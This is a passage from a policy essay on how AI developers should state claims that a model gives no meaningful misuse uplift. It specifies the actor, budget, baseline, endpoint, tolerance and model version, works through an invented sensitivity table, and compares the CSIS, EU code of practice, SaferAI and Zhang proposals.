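6. **Tolerance.** The company would like to replace "meaningfully" with "by more than five percentage points". The observed difference is three points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +8. The trial supports a tolerance of eight points and not one of five.
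7. **Model version and date.** The company tested the version of 15 September 2026, with its refusals removed, and finished on 30 October.

The full claim is then: "As of 30 October 2026, the 15 September version of our model, without refusals, raises the chance that a science graduate without laboratory training writes a workable plan for producing a harmless virus by at most eight percentage points over internet search without AI. This assumes about 40 hours of work over four weeks and 50 million tokens."

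Stated completely, the claim no longer mentions weapons. To draw a conclusion about weapons, the company needs a separate argument that the model would help no more with the real project than with the plan. The original announcement also depended on this argument but did not include it.

### One model, twelve answers

The next table applies the form to a different invented model. Each cell gives the chance of success without and with the model (p0 → p1), and whether a no-uplift claim holds with a tolerance of five percentage points. The last column applies an absolute tolerance of 5%.

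| Actor | Time | Internet search only | Search and current AI tools | Does the baseline flip the answer? | Absolute inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | One month | 0% → 1%: holds | 1% → 1%: holds | No | Holds |
| Novice | One year | 4% → 16%: **fails** | 13% → 17%: holds | Yes | Fails |
| Expert | One month | 10% → 22%: **fails** | 20% → 24%: holds | Yes | Fails |
| Expert | One year | 45% → 70%: **fails** | 62% → 71%: **fails** | No | Fails |
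| State programme | One month | 30% → 42%: **fails** | 39% → 43%: holds | Yes | Fails |
| State programme | One year | 95% → 97%: holds | 96% → 97%: holds | No | Fails |

Of the 20 ways to change one parameter by one step, for example from novice to expert or from a month to a year, ten change whether the no-uplift claim holds. More time can change the result in either direction. With internet search as the baseline, going from a month to a year makes the claim fail for the novice but hold for the state programme, which by then hardly needs the model.

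For absolute inability, three tests can settle all 12 cells, because p1 never falls when the actor gains skill, time or tools. If p1 is under 5% for novices with a month and every tool, it is also under 5% for novices with a month and fewer tools. If p1 exceeds 5% for novices with a year and only the model and search, it exceeds 5% for every actor with a year, whatever their tools. If p1 exceeds 5% for experts with a month and only the model and search, it also exceeds 5% for experts with more tools and for state programmes.

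No-uplift claims allow fewer inferences. As noted earlier, uplift can't exceed p1, and it can't exceed 1 − p0 either. Novices with a month have a p1 of 1%, so their uplift can't exceed one percentage point. A state programme with a year already succeeds 95% of the time without AI, so no model could add more than five points. The developer can fill in that row from evidence about what states have managed without AI, and doesn't need to test the model.

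That leaves the four middle rows, with eight cells. The three-group trial described earlier could cover both cells of a row if the group with the new model also has the current AI tools. In this example, comparing that group with the search-only group would overstate the uplift over search by only one or two points. But no one can recruit a state programme for a trial, so the developer has to use expert estimates for that row and should say so.

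### One hard test instead of many

A conservative developer might prefer a single test of the most capable plausible actor, with the largest plausible budget, against the weakest baseline, reasoning that a claim that holds in this case will hold in all others. Clymer and colleagues similarly want inability arguments to hold "in any realistic setting", including one where the AI system has substantial computing power.

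For absolute inability, the strategy nearly works. If a state programme with a year and the model had at most a 5% chance of success, every weaker actor would too, and none of them could gain more than five percentage points from the model. But the weakest baseline is the wrong choice, because the actor should have every other tool they could plausibly get. With a tolerance of 23%, the claim would hold for an expert with a month if they were tested with the model and search (a 22% chance of success), but not if they also had current AI tools (24%).

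If a state programme already succeeds at a task 95% of the time without the model, an absolute claim that it can't succeed with the model is false regardless of what the model adds. Testing an absolute claim is therefore most useful for tasks that even the strongest actor can't manage alone.

For no-uplift claims, the weakest baseline is usually the right choice, but the strongest actor and the most resources are the wrong ones. An evaluator who chose all three would test the state programme with a year and internet search, find an uplift of two points and conclude that the model adds almost nothing. They would miss the expert with the same year, who gains 25 points. As with the earlier figures on skill, uplift is largest for actors in the middle of the range.

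A cautious developer should therefore start by running control groups without the model for several actors and deadlines. The results show for which of these p0 is neither very low nor very high, and the developer can focus most of its testing on those. If the baseline stays fixed, it can reuse the control results for its next model.

### What existing proposals ask for

Several proposals already cover parts of this form. In August 2026 CSIS listed six things that tests of dangerous capabilities should measure. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow the European Commission's voluntary code of practice to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires those that do to write "systemic risk scenarios". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), a report from the risk-management organisation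 SaferAI, puts numbers on nine kinds of cyber attack. James Zhang's taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

| Field | CSIS | European Commission | Murray and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Novices, experts, organisations and states, without definitions | Left to the developer | RAND's five levels | Knowledge, AI skill and organisation |
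| Budget | What the actor already has, without sums | Left to the developer | RAND's sums and times | Tiers for money, time and infrastructure |
| Baseline | Tools the actor already has | None named | Attackers without useful AI | None |
| Endpoint | A stated harmful outcome | Left to the developer | Yearly losses in dollars | None |
| Tolerance | None | The developer's own, with a safety margin | None | None |
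| Version and date | Repeated tests | Model versions; regular updates | Benchmark scores instead of a named model | Actor profile dated before the results |

The CSIS list follows the marginal-risk approach of NIST's guidance. It has six items: the outcome; the actor; the obstacle that the model removes; the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the human and physical obstacles that remain; and whether the same ability also helps defenders. A developer could report all six without saying how much uplift it considers acceptable. CSIS also wants US agencies to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. This comparison would fill in the rows of a table like the one above, but the columns would still depend on whether "without" means without this model or without any model.

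The European code is vague about scenarios. Developers must write "appropriate" ones, and the glossary defines a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise". But an appendix requires testers to at least match the ability of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" to draw out what a model can do. A developer can't show that it has done this without deciding who those actors are, so the code indirectly requires developers to identify an actor.

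The drafters defined the threat of model theft precisely. The minimum outside threat is a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company. This is close to the third of RAND's levels. The drafters could have described a misuse actor just as briefly.

The code never specifies a baseline for misuse, but elsewhere it uses baselines that can change over time. A developer need not protect a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable one. The developer may also skip outside evaluation for a model that scores no higher than an approved "safe reference model", and may disregard minor increases that add no material risk. Since the newly approved model can apparently become the next reference, small increases could add up, as they did over the six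 releases in the earlier example.

The code's requirements on dates are stronger. The developer must report the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would stop holding, and must update the report if one of them occurs. The company in the rewritten claim could list a larger token budget or better software tools among these conditions. The developer must also send a new report for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

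The SaferAI models go furthest towards numbers. For each kind of attack, Murray and colleagues estimate:

expected yearly loss = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The full form of a claim limits only the third factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a gang makes 20 attempts a year and succeeds in 10% of them, and a model lets it make 60 attempts at the same success rate. The uplift per attempt is zero, but the expected number of successes a year rises from two to six. A developer can avoid this gap by choosing an endpoint such as "successful attacks in a year" instead of "success in one attempt". Murray and colleagues found that none of the four factors consistently drove the increase in risk, and that neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently gained more from AI.

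Murray and colleagues chose their nine scenarios only from attacks where they expected AI to help noticeably, so their finding that current AI increased the risk in seven of them doesn't show that it does so for most attacks. They also dropped hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure as unrealistic, although Goemans and colleagues had used a technical non-expert attacking such targets as their main example. Inability claims are often about such cases, where an actor has no chance today and the question is whether the model changes that. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks nobody currently attempts need a different kind of estimate, because there is no baseline figure to multiply.

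### Objections

A practical objection is that there are too many combinations to test. James Zhang's tiers allow 12,500 different attackers (five attributes have five tiers and one has four), before anyone chooses a baseline or an endpoint. Even collecting estimates instead of running tests is slow. For a single ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert, with a range and a reason for each.

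But a claim only has to cover the actors it names, and the developer can infer some results without testing. To save effort, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, for much the same reason that the state programme's row needed no test. For an actor between two tested ones, the uplift can't exceed the p1 of the more skilled minus the p0 of the less skilled. In the table, for example, a laboratory technician with a month and internet search would gain at most 22 points. That bound is too loose to clear the model, but it shows where another test is needed. The claim should list as open any combination that the developer has neither tested nor inferred.

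A second worry is that the details would help attackers. The fields themselves reveal little, since "a science graduate with 40 hours" tells an attacker nothing about how to cause harm. A full sensitivity table is riskier, because publishing that experts with a year gain 25 points would advertise the model to the people who could use it best. The European code offers a reasonable compromise. The EU's AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, and the public gets a summary. But the summary only has to describe the results at a high level, so a developer could leave out the actor and the baseline, which are safe to publish. CSIS proposes a better standard, asking developers to disclose enough about methods and limitations for an audit but no instructions that would enable misuse.

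It is harder to stop developers from choosing the parameters that suit them. Seven of the 12 cells in the table pass the no-uplift test, and a company could report any one of them completely and truthfully. A complete report at least lets critics see which cell the company picked. James Zhang would also have companies publish their actor profiles before testing. A public registry would record and date the profiles, and an outside auditor would check that the tests matched them. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which results would overturn their conclusion and whether they decided this in advance.

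Registration prevents a company from changing the actor after seeing the results, but the company can still register an actor it already expects to produce a passing result, which is easy to predict from tests of its previous model. An auditor who checks only that the tests match the profile wouldn't object. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that developers look for evidence against their own claims, for instance by replacing a proxy task that turns out to be unusually hard with an easier one. A regulator could require every developer to report the same few cells, including at least one in the middle rows, which would also make companies' claims comparable.

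Finally, putting a number on a guess can make it seem more reliable than it is. In the SaferAI report by Murray and colleagues, nine human experts estimated the risk in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, while a language model playing five invented experts estimated it in all nine scenarios. Where both made estimates, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. In two scenarios, the simulated experts' figures implied that current AI *reduces* risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' narrow ranges, which cut off the rare, very large losses in the baseline and so lowered the average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, carries the experts' uncertainty through to the final result, so the output is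 a range rather than a single figure.

A claim that uses the word "meaningfully" is as uncertain as one that uses numbers, and nobody can check it. With numbers, two experts who disagree can find out whether they differ about how many attackers there are or how often they succeed. To avoid false precision, the developer should publish the range and report a claim as "undetermined" when the evidence doesn't show whether it holds or fails. For example, if the uplift the model gives an expert over current AI tools could be anything from 3 to 15 points, a claim with a tolerance of five is undetermined.
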